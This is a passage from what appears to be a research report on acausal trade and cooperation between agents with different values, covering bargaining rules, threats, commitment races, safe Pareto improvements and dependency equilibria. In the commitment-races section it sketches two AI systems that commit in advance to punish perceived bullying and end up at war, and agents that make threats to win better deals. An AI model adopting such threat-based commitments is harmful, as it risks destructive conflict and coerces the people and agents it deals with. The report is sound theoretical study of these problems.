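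Σ p(t′ | t) [u_{t′,t}(β_{t′}) − u_{t′,t}(α_{t′})] > p(t | t) [u_{t,t}(α_t) − u_{t,t}(β_t)],

where the sum now leaves out t itself. (Treutlein's summary prints the terms in the first bracket in the opposite order, but his explanation requires this one.) The left side is what she expects to gain when other types cooperate. The right side is what she expects to lose when players of her own type do. Finnveden's condition for a large world weighs the same two amounts, using the sizes of the groups where Treutlein uses beliefs about types.

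If players of type t are certain that everyone shares their type, they have nobody to trade with. If they give some other type a probability of zero, that type can't benefit them. When all types have the same beliefs about the population, trade may be possible, depending on their options. Treutlein concludes that differences in belief generally reduce the gains from trade. He also argues that p(t′ | t) can account for doubts about whether others are superrational or similar enough to cooperate, so the model needs no separate term for them.

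He then calculates the gains for two types with equal resources, who each get diminishing returns from spending on either type's values. If utility rises with the square root of spending, the gains fall roughly with the square of each type's belief in the other. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease," following Stuart Armstrong. As the belief falls, each type gives less to the other and also puts less weight on what it might receive. A short calculation for the symmetric version of this case gives these figures:

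| Probability that another player has the other type | Share of resources each type gives to the other's values | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains shrink more slowly as the belief falls.

The square-root case has no threshold like the 0.8 in the transfer game, because the first small contribution to a neglected goal achieves so much that some exchange is always worthwhile. But at a belief of 10%, the gain is so small that the effort of working out the other type's values could easily cancel it.

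### Beliefs about beliefs

Alice also needs to know what Bob believes about her. Suppose only her gift is uncertain, and both put q at 0.85. Bob would pay up to about $2.12 and Alice needs $2, so both could gain. But if Alice thinks Bob puts q at 0.75, she expects him to pay at most about $1.87, and she keeps her dollar. Even if she knows Bob's estimate, he may wrongly think that she doesn't, expect her to refuse, and refuse himself. The same mistake can occur at every further level of beliefs about beliefs.

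Exact copies avoid this regress because they have the same estimates and know that they do. Treutlein's players avoid it because they share the prior p, from which each can calculate what every type believes, what every type believes about the others' beliefs, and so on. Alice and Bob have no common history or evidence that would give them the same prior. If each has to guess at the prior, they face the regress again. Treutlein considers relaxing the assumption of a shared prior important future work.

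### Cooperation heuristics

Gloor (2018), in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, suggests that people use simple rules instead of trying to calculate an ideal compromise. (MSR, or multiverse-wide superrationality, is an older name for evidential cooperation in large worlds.) One such "cooperation heuristic" is to help other value systems when a small sacrifice would benefit them considerably, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. Oesterheld offers similar rules, such as favouring aims that many value systems share. He also suggests that people with opposing aims and roughly equal support stop working against each other and spend the money on something both value.

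Following a rule of this kind requires knowing much less about other agents' beliefs. Alice needs a rough idea of what others value and some reason to think they will follow a similar rule, but she doesn't have to estimate what Bob thinks she believes about his tastes. Gloor considers the rule of helping others when it requires little sacrifice vague but unlikely to go wrong, and expects it to achieve far less than the largest possible gains.

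More ambitious rules depend on what other agents will notice. Gloor imagines two value systems: Straightforwardism, whose priorities most others share, and Complicatedism, which is hard to help. A Straightforwardist may be tempted to do whatever is obviously good for the majority, expecting others to do the same. But she finds this rule attractive because it favours her, and Complicatedists don't have that reason to adopt it. A Complicatedist who also works only on the majority's projects is relying on agents elsewhere to look for unusual chances to help Complicatedism, although she isn't looking for such chances to help anyone else. Gloor also calls these errors "superrationalizing," meaning that the agent thinks she is following one rule but is guided by another.

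Gloor would limit the guesswork by including only value systems found on Earth. People could ask those who hold them what would help, and adjust for values that are common here only through historical accident. They could also choose at random which unfamiliar values to study, giving the more common ones a higher chance. He doesn't think the compromise has to include as many value systems as possible, because each additional one takes attention from the rest. If people on Earth cooperate mainly with holders of values they know, this is evidence that civilizations with very different values do the same.

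Buhler doubts that even modest efforts would be worthwhile. Gloor's restriction also excludes some of the partners that acausal trade was meant to reach. If nobody in Alice's region wants staples and nobody in Bob's wants paperclips, neither will include the other in a trade. Alice can benefit only if paperclip makers elsewhere live among agents with other values, who can learn what paperclip makers want by meeting them.

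## Dividing the gains

Players who choose the same option in a symmetric game get the same payoff, so they don't have to decide how to divide the gains. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that an agent can't expect to gain at an identical agent's expense if both follow the same strategy. Agents who differ may disagree about who should get most of the gains, so cooperation between them becomes, in his words, "a negotiation rather than a simple decision."

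Armstrong's theory lets agents cooperate by adopting a "self-confirming linking," a belief about how their decisions are related that comes true if both hold it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because two players who believe it will both cooperate. If they instead believe "we will make opposite choices," both will defect, so the belief turns out false.

In the transfer game, suppose both players are certain that either Alice pays $1 and Bob sends $3, or neither does anything. Each then prefers to go ahead, so the belief comes true. But the same would happen if they were certain of $2 or $4 instead of $3. Armstrong accepts that his theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way of dividing the gains.

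### Equal gains and the Nash solution

With a dependence c of 0.5, any payment between $2 and $2.50 benefits both players. If Bob sends t dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − t. Finnveden's payment of $2.33 makes these gains equal.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution, which is a separate idea from the Nash equilibrium, is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. They measure these gains from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. If xᵢ is party i's payoff and dᵢ is her payoff at the disagreement point, two parties should maximize

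(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂).

Although Finnveden doesn't apply this rule to the transfer game, the calculation is simple. Neither player gains anything without a deal, so the product of their expected gains is (0.5t − 1)(2.5 − t). This is zero at $2 and $2.50 and highest halfway between them, at $2.25. Alice then expects to gain about $0.13 and Bob $0.25.

Bob does better under the Nash solution because the dependence is weak. Each extra dollar he promises costs him a dollar but raises Alice's expected gain by only 50 cents. If c were 1, he would send $3 under both rules, and each player would gain $2.

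The equal-gains rule requires a way to compare one party's gains with the other's. In the transfer game both players count in dollars, which makes this look easy. Finnveden's paperclip and staple makers have no common unit. In his large-world example, each cooperating staple maker makes k paperclips, and both sides gain if k is between 2 and 3. Alice expects a gain of 100,000(k − 2) paperclips and Bob expects 200,000(3 − k) staples. The two rules then give these values of k:

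| Units | Equal gains | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Single paperclips and single staples | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| Single paperclips and boxes of 100 staples | 2.02 | 2.5 |

Counting staples in boxes divides Bob's gain, and therefore the product, by 100 for every value of k, so the same k still gives the highest product. Under the equal-gains rule, however, Alice and Bob have to decide how many staples matter as much as one paperclip. The same problem can arise with money. If a dollar mattered ten times as much to Alice as to Bob, equal gains would require a payment of about $2.08 instead of $2.33, while the Nash solution would still be $2.25.

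### Incompatible demands

Either rule works if both parties use it. Incompatible demands can ruin a deal, as they did when Alice's program required at least $3 and Bob's offered at most $2. Any payment between $1 and $5 would have given them $4 to share, but both got nothing. Even players who predict each other perfectly can fail this way without programs if c is 1 and each acts only if their own demand is met.

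A much smaller difference can have the same effect. With c at 0.5, Alice might hold out for $2.33 while Bob refuses to go above $2.25. She would be better off accepting $2.25 than getting nothing, but if Bob can predict that she will accept anything above $2, he has a reason to send her only $2.01. Each of them benefits from holding firm as long as the other doesn't.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can happen even when programs read each other's code. In one example, two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0.

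Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but yields to an opponent that always insists. Always insisting is the best choice against such a program, so both submit programs that always insist, and the meeting doesn't take place. Both were wrong about what the other would submit, and the programs could read each other only after their owners had chosen them.

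Similarity can restrain the parties if each expects the other to be about equally demanding. One party's demand for more than half is then evidence that the other will do the same, in which case both get nothing. When c is 1, half of the $4 is an obvious target, and Bob should send $3. When c is 0.5, "half" could mean half of the combined expected gains, which makes the payment $2.33, or the midpoint of the possible payments, which is $2.25.

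Treutlein gives a more general reason to doubt that correlation can determine how the gains are divided. He uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which the players' beliefs link their actions and each player's action is best given what it indicates about the others' actions. Treutlein proves that any outcome that makes someone better off than in a Nash equilibrium, and nobody worse off, can be a dependency equilibrium. Such beliefs could therefore support any payment that benefits both Alice and Bob.

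### Choosing the weights in a compromise

Instead of bargaining over a particular deal, the parties could agree on a compromise utility function and each maximize it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, published in 1955, limits the form this function can take. It assumes that the parties and the compromise all rank gambles by expected utility. It also assumes that if every party likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. The compromise must then be equivalent to a weighted sum,

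u* = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ,

where the weights λᵢ are zero or positive. (Harsanyi's proof contained an error, but others have since proved the theorem correctly.)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Oesterheld notes that it even allows a party to put all the weight on her own utility. He argues that parties who favour themselves miss some of the gains from trade. Suppose each of two agents can either gain 10 units for her own values or give the other 11. If both count their own values 20% more heavily, each values her own 10 units at 12 and keeps them rather than give the other 11. Each then gets 10 units, but would have got 11 if they had helped each other.

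Treutlein proves a related result for agents whose contributions add up separately and who can trade one goal off smoothly against another. If they use different weights, they always miss some improvement that would benefit everyone. For example, Alice's weights might lead her to stop at a point where making one more paperclip would mean making three fewer staples, while Bob stops where it would mean making two fewer. If Alice then made one fewer paperclip and Bob made one more, there would be the same number of paperclips and one more staple.

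The parties therefore need a common set of weights. Harsanyi proposed equal weights, which might appeal to someone who didn't know which party she would be. But a utility function has no natural scale. In Oesterheld's cake game, player 2 likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla. Her utility could be 4 for a strawberry cake and 1 for a vanilla, or 400 and 100. Both describe the same preferences, but with equal weights, the second would make her preferences count a hundred times as much.

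Range normalization avoids this by setting each party's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Oesterheld objects that it can leave someone worse off than no compromise at all. If a millionaire and a beggar give both their preferences equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's aims and gets very little back. Problems also arise between agents with equal resources. Suppose one agent cares mostly about an outcome that is rarely attainable, while another only divides outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions can bring the second agent from 0 to 1 but make little difference to the first, so a compromise would usually serve the second.

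Variance normalization scales the utility functions to have equal variance across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld considers it promising because Owen Cotton-Barratt has shown that, under certain assumptions, it gives everyone the same voting power. Treutlein offers a counterexample. Player 1 can give up one unit of utility to give player 2 three units. Player 2's only alternative to her preferred action would make her lose one unit and player 1 lose three. If all four outcomes count equally, the two utility functions already have the same variance, and their sum is highest when player 1 makes the sacrifice. The method therefore requires player 1 to lose one unit and get nothing in return. The players had no trade to make, because no arrangement could have benefited player 1.

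Oesterheld proposes choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, as Finnveden's $2.33 does. This also requires comparing utilities, but a mistaken comparison does less harm because it changes how much each party gains, as in the table of paperclips and staples, without leaving anyone worse off.

Oesterheld leaves two questions open. One is whether to measure a party's gain against a world where nobody compromises or against one where only that party stays out. The other is how to treat values that many parties share. A party may gain little by joining if others who want the same things have already joined. Oesterheld suggests making the gains proportional to the resources that each value system contributes.

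As in the cake game, sometimes no weights produce the required division. In the transfer game with c = 1, each dollar Bob sends takes as much from him as it gives to Alice. Depending on the weights, the best payment is therefore everything he has or nothing, or else all payments are equally good. Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first. When the trade-offs are smooth, the parties can then work out which weights lead to it.

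### Why agents might converge on the Nash solution

Parties who can't communicate need a rule that the others are likely to choose too. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be such a Schelling point, partly because it follows from a few plausible conditions:

- Nobody ends up worse off than without a deal.
- No other deal would be better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Rescaling a party's utility function doesn't change the deal.
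- Swapping the parties' names doesn't change how the rule treats them.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the deal.

The last condition distinguishes the Nash solution from its best-known alternative, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have gained. Suppose c is 1 and Bob has only $4 to send. The Nash solution is still $3, because the players wouldn't have chosen a payment above $4. But Alice can now gain at most $3, while Bob could still gain $4. If the players don't randomize, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has Bob send about $2.71, so that each gets four sevenths of their own maximum.

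Treutlein also points to models of ordinary bargaining. In one, the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries some chance that the talks end for good. As that chance approaches zero, their deal gets closer to the Nash solution. He adds that maximizing a product is a simple idea that other civilizations would probably discover early. He found more than ten times as many papers on Google Scholar about the Nash solution as about its rival, though he admits that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain some of this.

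This is weak evidence about what distant agents would choose. Treutlein describes his argument from plausible conditions as a judgment about psychology. Finnveden, writing about the same kind of cooperation, thought equal gains were the most natural choice in the transfer game. Treutlein might agree, since he thinks equal gains make sense when the parties share a currency that both value equally. But agents who use one rule for money and another for everything else must also agree on which cases count as money.

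### Threats and early commitments

Because both rules measure gains from the disagreement point, a party can get a better deal by making the other's position without a deal worse. Treutlein illustrates this with the following game, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Bottom is always best for the row player and Centre for the column player, so selfish players get 3 each. A Nash solution measured from that point gives them 4 each. But the column player could threaten to choose Right if they fail to agree, which would leave him with 2 instead of 3 and the row player with −3 instead of 3. Measured from those lower payoffs, the Nash solution gives the row player 2.5 and the column player 4.75. The row player now gets less than the 3 she would have got if both had been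 selfish, even though the column player never has to carry out his threat.

Treutlein doubts that such threats should count. They work only if the column player can commit to an act that harms him, and a rational opponent might refuse to give in. Treutlein expects threats to matter even less between agents who never communicate, but he considers the choice of disagreement point unsettled.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents who look only at the expected consequences of their options, however those options came about. Such an agent gives in to any threat it believes, and makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. Two such agents therefore each want to commit first. If Bob irrevocably resolves to send $1.01 in return for Alice's payment and she learns of this, her best reply is to pay and gain one cent. If Alice has already resolved to accept no less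 than $4.99 and Bob learns of it, his best reply is to send that amount and gain only one cent himself.

Agents who never meet can also be in a race to commit first, because the race depends on the order in which they learn about each other. An agent who studies another before committing may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. Adopting an updateless policy is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to adopt one early too.

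The danger is that both agents commit before learning what the other has done. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, they go to war. In the transfer game where Bob has $4, this 29-cent disagreement would cost the players $4.

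One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race gives them a reason to commit before they have thought it through. All of them would benefit if everyone took longer to learn, but each gains by committing sooner. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad he couldn't bind himself to this. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big.

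### Renegotiating after a clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to make clashes less harmful, called a safe Pareto improvement. The parties change how they would act so that, whatever would have happened otherwise, nobody does worse and sometimes someone does better. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither has to moderate its demands, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

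DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to program games. Each player submits a program that contains a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same better one, it plays its part in the better one.
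4. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done against the other's default.

In the scheduling game, each default can still be to insist on its owner's favourite slot. If both rules replace a clash with the third slot, the meeting takes place and each person gets 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken a player's bargaining position, as long as she need not accept less than the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome. Players who follow their own beliefs can therefore guarantee themselves at least that payoff without agreeing in advance on a particular improvement. In the scheduling game, each player can guarantee herself at least 1.

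In the transfer game, the guarantee doesn't ensure either player a gain, because some efficient outcomes give Alice no gain and others give Bob none. The players could still end up without a deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be raised in general. Renegotiation protects players from outcomes worse than every efficient one, but it doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

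The guarantee could still help against threats. In Treutlein's game, every efficient outcome gives each player at least 2. If both players expect a failed negotiation to end at 2 each instead of −3 and 2, the Nash solution is 4 each again, and the column player gains nothing by threatening. This depends on the proof's assumption that nobody treats a program worse for being willing to renegotiate. If the row player gives in only to opponents who refuse to renegotiate, the column player has a reason to refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

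### Leaving someone out

With three or more parties, some may do better by making a separate deal. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving it. The Nash solution is not always coalitionally stable. In one of his examples, three players get 3 each if all are selfish. The first two can raise their payoffs to 5 each by cooperating with each other. They can also help the third player a lot, but he can do little for them. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, even though the third contributes nothing. The first two would therefore do better by cooperating only with each other.

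Treutlein proves that if the players' contributions add up separately, a stable outcome always exists, as long as those left out can make their own deals but not threats. That outcome may leave a player worse off than if everyone had been selfish. He therefore suggests measuring each player's gains from what she could get if the others made the efficient deals among themselves that were worst for her. That isn't enough to make the Nash solution stable. In the example above, each player would still start from 3, so the Nash solution would be the same and the first two would still want to leave.

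In Finnveden's game with three buttons, Ida and Jon can get $2 each by leaving Kay out, in which case she loses $2. If she joins them, the three players' total rises by a dollar, which they have to divide. Any stable deal therefore leaves Kay with a loss of between $1 and $2. Finnveden's figure of $1.50 for her loss gives her half of the extra dollar. If the players measure their gains relative to the deal between Ida and Jon, both equal gains and the Nash solution give each player a third of the dollar, so Kay loses about $1.67. Kay could reply that Ida and Jon are acting as one party and should get one share between them.

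## Whether trade between different agents reduces to the symmetric case

Exact copies have no gains to divide, whereas Ida, Jon and Kay have to settle on shares before they can cooperate. Trade between different agents may therefore be a separate mechanism, or it may be the symmetry argument at work in a harder setting. A theory that covers such trade generalizes the symmetry argument only if it passes three tests:

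- In symmetric games, it gives the same answer as the symmetry argument.
- In other games, it also gives a definite answer.
- Agents have the same reason to cooperate in both.

The test about reasons rules out theories that pass the other two by accident. If the police fined defectors heavily enough, twins would cooperate and so would Alice and Bob, but the fine would have nothing to do with how anyone reasons. Two theories from earlier in the report don't always give a definite answer. Fourny's perfect prediction sometimes eliminates every outcome, and the two versions of Roemer's Kantian equilibrium can give different results.

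### The cake machine

An asymmetric game may turn out to be symmetric if the players choose before they know which position they will be in. Oesterheld gives an example with two agents who will each receive two buttons tomorrow and can press only one. One button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20% more to the other agent. The buttons control a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, and the agents will learn which when the buttons arrive. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. They can't communicate, but their decisions about cooperation are perfectly correlated.

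Suppose the two flavours are equally likely, and an agent can send herself one cake or the other agent 1.2 cakes. A cake is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. The table gives the results of three policies.

| Policy | Agent 1, if the cake is vanilla | Agent 2, if the cake is vanilla | What each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their own cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
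| Both send cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| All the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

If the agents wait until they know the flavour, the second policy looks natural, because both gain from it. Oesterheld reaches it by giving agent 1's utility twice the weight of agent 2's once they know the cake is vanilla. A vanilla cake then counts equally whoever eats it, so each agent should press the button that delivers more cake. If they choose on the first day, equal weights look natural and lead to the third policy. Both agents expect more from it than from the second, so Oesterheld concludes that they should commit before they learn the flavour.

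On the first day, swapping both the agents and the flavours leaves the game unchanged. Each agent can adopt the rule "keep the cake if I prefer this flavour, and otherwise send it," which is the same rule for both even though it will lead them to press different buttons. The symmetry argument therefore applies, and this rule gives the highest expected utility if both adopt it. This works even though the agents know that their tastes differ, as long as they don't know the flavour.

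### Choosing before one knows one's values

Alice and Bob want different things and already know it, so ignorance about the flavour doesn't help them. To make their case symmetric, they would have to choose as if they did not yet know their values.

Some agents might really be in that position. Suppose two machines run the same program, which makes each want more of whichever product it first sees in its region. One machine sees a paperclip and the other a staple. Before they look, they have the same information and their values don't yet differ, so they would choose the same policy. Each could resolve to make whichever product contributes more to both goals, whatever it later wants.

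In an online discussion of agents with the same source code but different utility functions, one commenter argued that very intelligent agents would, as soon as they started running, replace their selfish aims with something like a weighted sum of the aims of all their copies. Each copy's weight would be the probability, at the start, of turning out to be that copy. Since the copies reason identically until they observe something, the commenter thought that a deal between them "barely feels like trade at all." The commenter considered trade between agents with different source code a much harder problem, which nobody could yet formalize.

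An updateless agent might treat her values like any other fact she has learned, and choose the policy that looked best before she learned them. Treutlein makes this claim about updateless decision theory (UDT) in the title of a 2018 post, *UDT is "updateless" about its utility function*. If the claim is right, an agent who follows UDT evaluates policies as if she had started out ignorant of her values, even if she never was.

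On this view, cooperation between agents with different values passes all three tests: the answer in symmetric games stays the same, other games become symmetric once the players consider them abstractly enough, and the reason for cooperating is still that identical reasoners will choose alike.

### What the prior has to supply

The answer is definite only if the agents agree on a prior, the probabilities they assigned before they learned anything. In the cake machine, let p be the probability of strawberry. Agent 1 expects 4.4p from the rule that gives all the cake to whoever prefers it, and 1.2 + 1.2p if both send their cake to the other. She prefers the rule only if p exceeds 0.375, and agent 2 prefers it only if p is below 0.625. If p is 0.9, agent 2 expects 0.44 from the rule and 1.1 from keeping his own cake.

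The game is symmetric only when p is 0.5. Otherwise, the agents can tell on the first day who is likely to do better, and they have to bargain over the rule. They also have to agree on p. If agent 1 thinks strawberry has a 35% chance and agent 2 thinks it has a 65% chance, each expects to lose from the rule, and both would rather exchange cakes the next day.

A prior over values has a larger effect. In an earlier example, Alice could make one paperclip or six staples, and Bob could make two paperclips or two staples. Suppose both started out as the same program, which had probability q of coming to want paperclips by its own estimate, and that a paperclip is worth as much to a paperclip maker as a staple is to a staple maker. Before the program knows what it will want, it should value a paperclip at q and a staple at 1 − q. Alice should then make staples if 6(1 − q) is greater than q, and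 Bob should make paperclips if q is greater than 1 − q.

| Probability of wanting paperclips | Alice makes | Bob makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 6 staples | 2 staples | 8 staples |
| Between 50% and about 86% | 6 staples | 2 paperclips | 2 paperclips, 6 staples |
| Above about 86% | 1 paperclip | 2 paperclips | 3 paperclips |

Without cooperation, Alice makes one paperclip and Bob makes two staples. Only the policy in the middle row improves on this for both. If q were 40%, Alice would have to put all her resources into staples and would end up with no paperclips.

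The choice of utility units also matters. If a paperclip were worth twice as much to a paperclip maker as a staple is to a staple maker, the middle row would cover probabilities between 33% and 75%. The prior and the units together determine how much each agent's values count, as the weights do in a compromise utility function. Agents who disagree about weights could express the same disagreement by choosing different priors, so reasoning from an earlier point of view doesn't settle their disagreement.

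Priors also affect bargaining between players who already know their own values. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised a version of the Nash solution for two players who are unsure of each other's type. As Treutlein describes it, the solution raises each possible type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability, then multiplies the results. The gains of types with lower prior probabilities therefore have less influence on the deal.

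### Agents who never shared a starting point

Alice and Bob don't run the same program, and they may never have shared a starting point or been unsure what to want.

Oesterheld points out that in counterfactual mugging, an agent can still benefit from committing after the coin has landed, as long as she hasn't seen it. Someone who discovers decision theory late in life can therefore still become updateless about whatever she doesn't know. But this argument doesn't apply to Alice's values, because she already knows that she wants paperclips.

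Another participant in the online discussion raised similar doubts even about copies. A copy might need an external device to change its program, and so might have to observe something first. It might not know that other copies exist. Two selfish humans could hardly adopt the average of their aims without major changes to their brains. The commenter replied that the argument was mostly about idealized updateless agents, not humans.

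An agent who sets her values aside also needs another way to judge policies. She could average over the values she might have had, but she would have to list them, assign each a probability, and choose units for comparing them. She could go back to earlier preferences, including preferences about how her values should develop, if she ever had any. Either way, she is deciding how much other people's aims should count. This is closer to ethics than to working out how to get the most paperclips, and Alice may ask why a paperclip maximizer should do it.

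Treutlein's own model does not go this far. Its players share a prior, but they judge policies after learning their own types. He prefers this because it allows the players to have different beliefs. He is unsure how far cooperation would break down without a common prior.

Even agents who shared a starting point may want to leave the agreement. Once agent 1 learns that the machine makes vanilla cake, the rule gives her nothing. She could get 1 by keeping her cake, or 1.2 by making a new deal with agent 2. Like No. 1 on the donation ladder, she will accept the loss only if she committed beforehand or was already updateless.

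Oesterheld doubts that this will happen often when agents cooperate across the universe. An agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of what cooperators elsewhere can do, and how their actions affect different values, to know that a set of weights is bad for her overall. A compromise that hurts her values in her own region may help them in others. He adds that if a discovery would shift the weights considerably, it would be important for agents to become updateless before making it.

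This reply works for Alice's circumstances, which she mostly doesn't know, but not for her values. The reduction therefore works well for agents who want different things but are equally uncertain about their positions, like the cake lovers on the first day, and for copies whose values diverged after they were made. For agents with separate origins, it works only if they have some reason to choose as if they had a common origin.

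### Dependency equilibria

Both kinds of cooperation might also be cases of a more general concept, without either reducing to the other. One candidate is Spohn's dependency equilibrium, which starts from a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions. Treutlein interprets these probabilities as the players' shared beliefs, not as instructions to randomize. A player can use them to work out, for each action available to her, what the others will probably do if she takes it. In a dependency equilibrium, every action with positive probability must be at least as good for her as any alternative when compared this way.

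The definition needs one refinement. If the players are certain to cooperate, defection has a probability of zero, and nobody can calculate what would probably happen given an event of probability zero. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of distributions s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on that gets closer and closer to the distribution s. Each distribution in the sequence gives every action some positive probability. Let EUᵢ(sᵣ; a) be the utility that player i expects under sᵣ if she takes action a. Then s is a dependency equilibrium if there is such a sequence for which every player i and every action a with a positive probability under s satisfy

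lim EUᵢ(sᵣ; a) ≥ lim EUᵢ(sᵣ; a′) for every alternative a′,

where both limits are taken as r grows.

Mutual cooperation between twins meets this condition. Let sᵣ give probability 1 − 1/r to both cooperating and 1/r to both defecting. However large r is, a twin who cooperates expects the other to cooperate and gets $1,000,000, while one who defects expects the other to defect and gets $1,000. Cooperation is therefore always better, and the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1 as r grows.

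The link between the twins can be much weaker. Let d be the probability, in the limit, that the other defects if one of them does. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000, since the other is almost certain to cooperate too. Defecting is worth $1,001,000 minus $1,000,000 × d. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium as long as d is at least 0.001, the same threshold Lewis found for the dependence c.

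Game theorists already had a concept for players whose actions are correlated, the correlated equilibrium. At a traffic light, for example, one driver goes when the other stops, and neither gains by ignoring the light because the other will still obey it. But players in a correlated equilibrium evaluate a different action by assuming that the others will act as before. Under that assumption, each twin does better by defecting, so Treutlein regards the concept as unsuitable for evidential reasoning.

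The symmetry argument corresponds to one set of beliefs. Suppose the players in a symmetric game are certain, at every step of the sequence, that they will all choose the same option. A player who chooses v then expects u(v, …, v), so only the best shared choice can have positive probability in the limit. This is the rule Fourny derived from Hofstadter's argument. If the players instead treat their choices as independent at every step, a player's action is no evidence about what the others will do, and the condition for a dependency equilibrium reduces to that for a Nash equilibrium. Superrational players and ordinary game theorists can therefore both use dependency equilibrium, and they disagree only about which beliefs are justified.

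### Too many equilibria

Dependency equilibrium doesn't give a single answer even for twins, because it allows both sets of beliefs. Treutlein proves that every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection qualifies along with mutual cooperation. To get only mutual cooperation, one has to add the assumption that the players believe they will choose alike, which the symmetry argument was supposed to establish.

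The range is even wider in asymmetric games. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium without making anyone worse off is a dependency equilibrium, extending Spohn's result for two players. The proof relies on a convenient choice of beliefs. The players are almost certain of the outcome, but think that if any one of them did something else, the others would act as in the Nash equilibrium. Departing from the outcome then looks like bad news to everyone.

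This rules out little in the transfer game. Suppose Alice and Bob are almost certain that she will pay her $1 and he will send $3. Alice expects Bob to send nothing if she doesn't pay, and Bob expects Alice not to pay if he sends any amount other than $3. Each then gains $2 by keeping to the deal and nothing by departing from it. The same construction supports each of the 401 deals that the program game allows.

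Some dependency equilibria leave a player worse off than if everyone had been selfish. In Treutlein's game with a threat, selfish players get 3 each. In another outcome, Top-Centre, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 5. Top-Centre is a dependency equilibrium if the row player believes that the column player would choose Right if she chose anything other than Top, which would leave her with −3 or less. This belief is enough to make her choose Top, even if the column player never threatens her.

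The concept does exclude some forms of cooperation. Treutlein describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is equally likely to have either of two types. A cooperator produces 2 units for every player, herself included. A defector produces 3 for each player of her own type, herself included, and nothing for the other type. Players of the same type always act alike. With only one other player, who has a 50% chance of sharing her type, each player expects 4 if all cooperate and 4.5 if all defect, so no beliefs can make cooperation an equilibrium. With ten other players, each expects 22 if all cooperate and 18 if all defect, and cooperation is an equilibrium. As in Finnveden's large world, a player's own sacrifice matters less as the number of other players grows.

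Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed another broad concept, which also applies to asymmetric games. They assume that players are rational, would still be rational if one of them chose differently, and all believe this. A player can then reject an option only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other option. Otherwise, the players' choices could be linked in a way that makes it the better option. They also call an outcome individually rational if every player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself.

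Fourny proves that the outcome chosen by superrational players in a symmetric game always meets both conditions. In one of his examples, these conditions are enough to find it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 9 | 8, 6 | 5, 1 |
| **B** | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 4, 2 |
| **C** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Option C gives a player at most 3 and option A gives at least 5, so both players reject C. Once C is rejected, B gives at most 7 and A gives at least 8, so both choose A and get 9 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible payoffs from cooperating and defecting overlap. Neither player can reject either option, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection pass. In the transfer game, the two conditions allow the same 401 deals and also allow the players to make no deal.

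Treutlein acknowledges that dependency equilibria alone barely narrow down what players should expect from one another. He therefore adds the Nash bargaining solution, and shows that it is a dependency equilibrium if the players measure their gains relative to the selfish outcome. When c is 1, this leaves $3 as the only possible payment in the transfer game.

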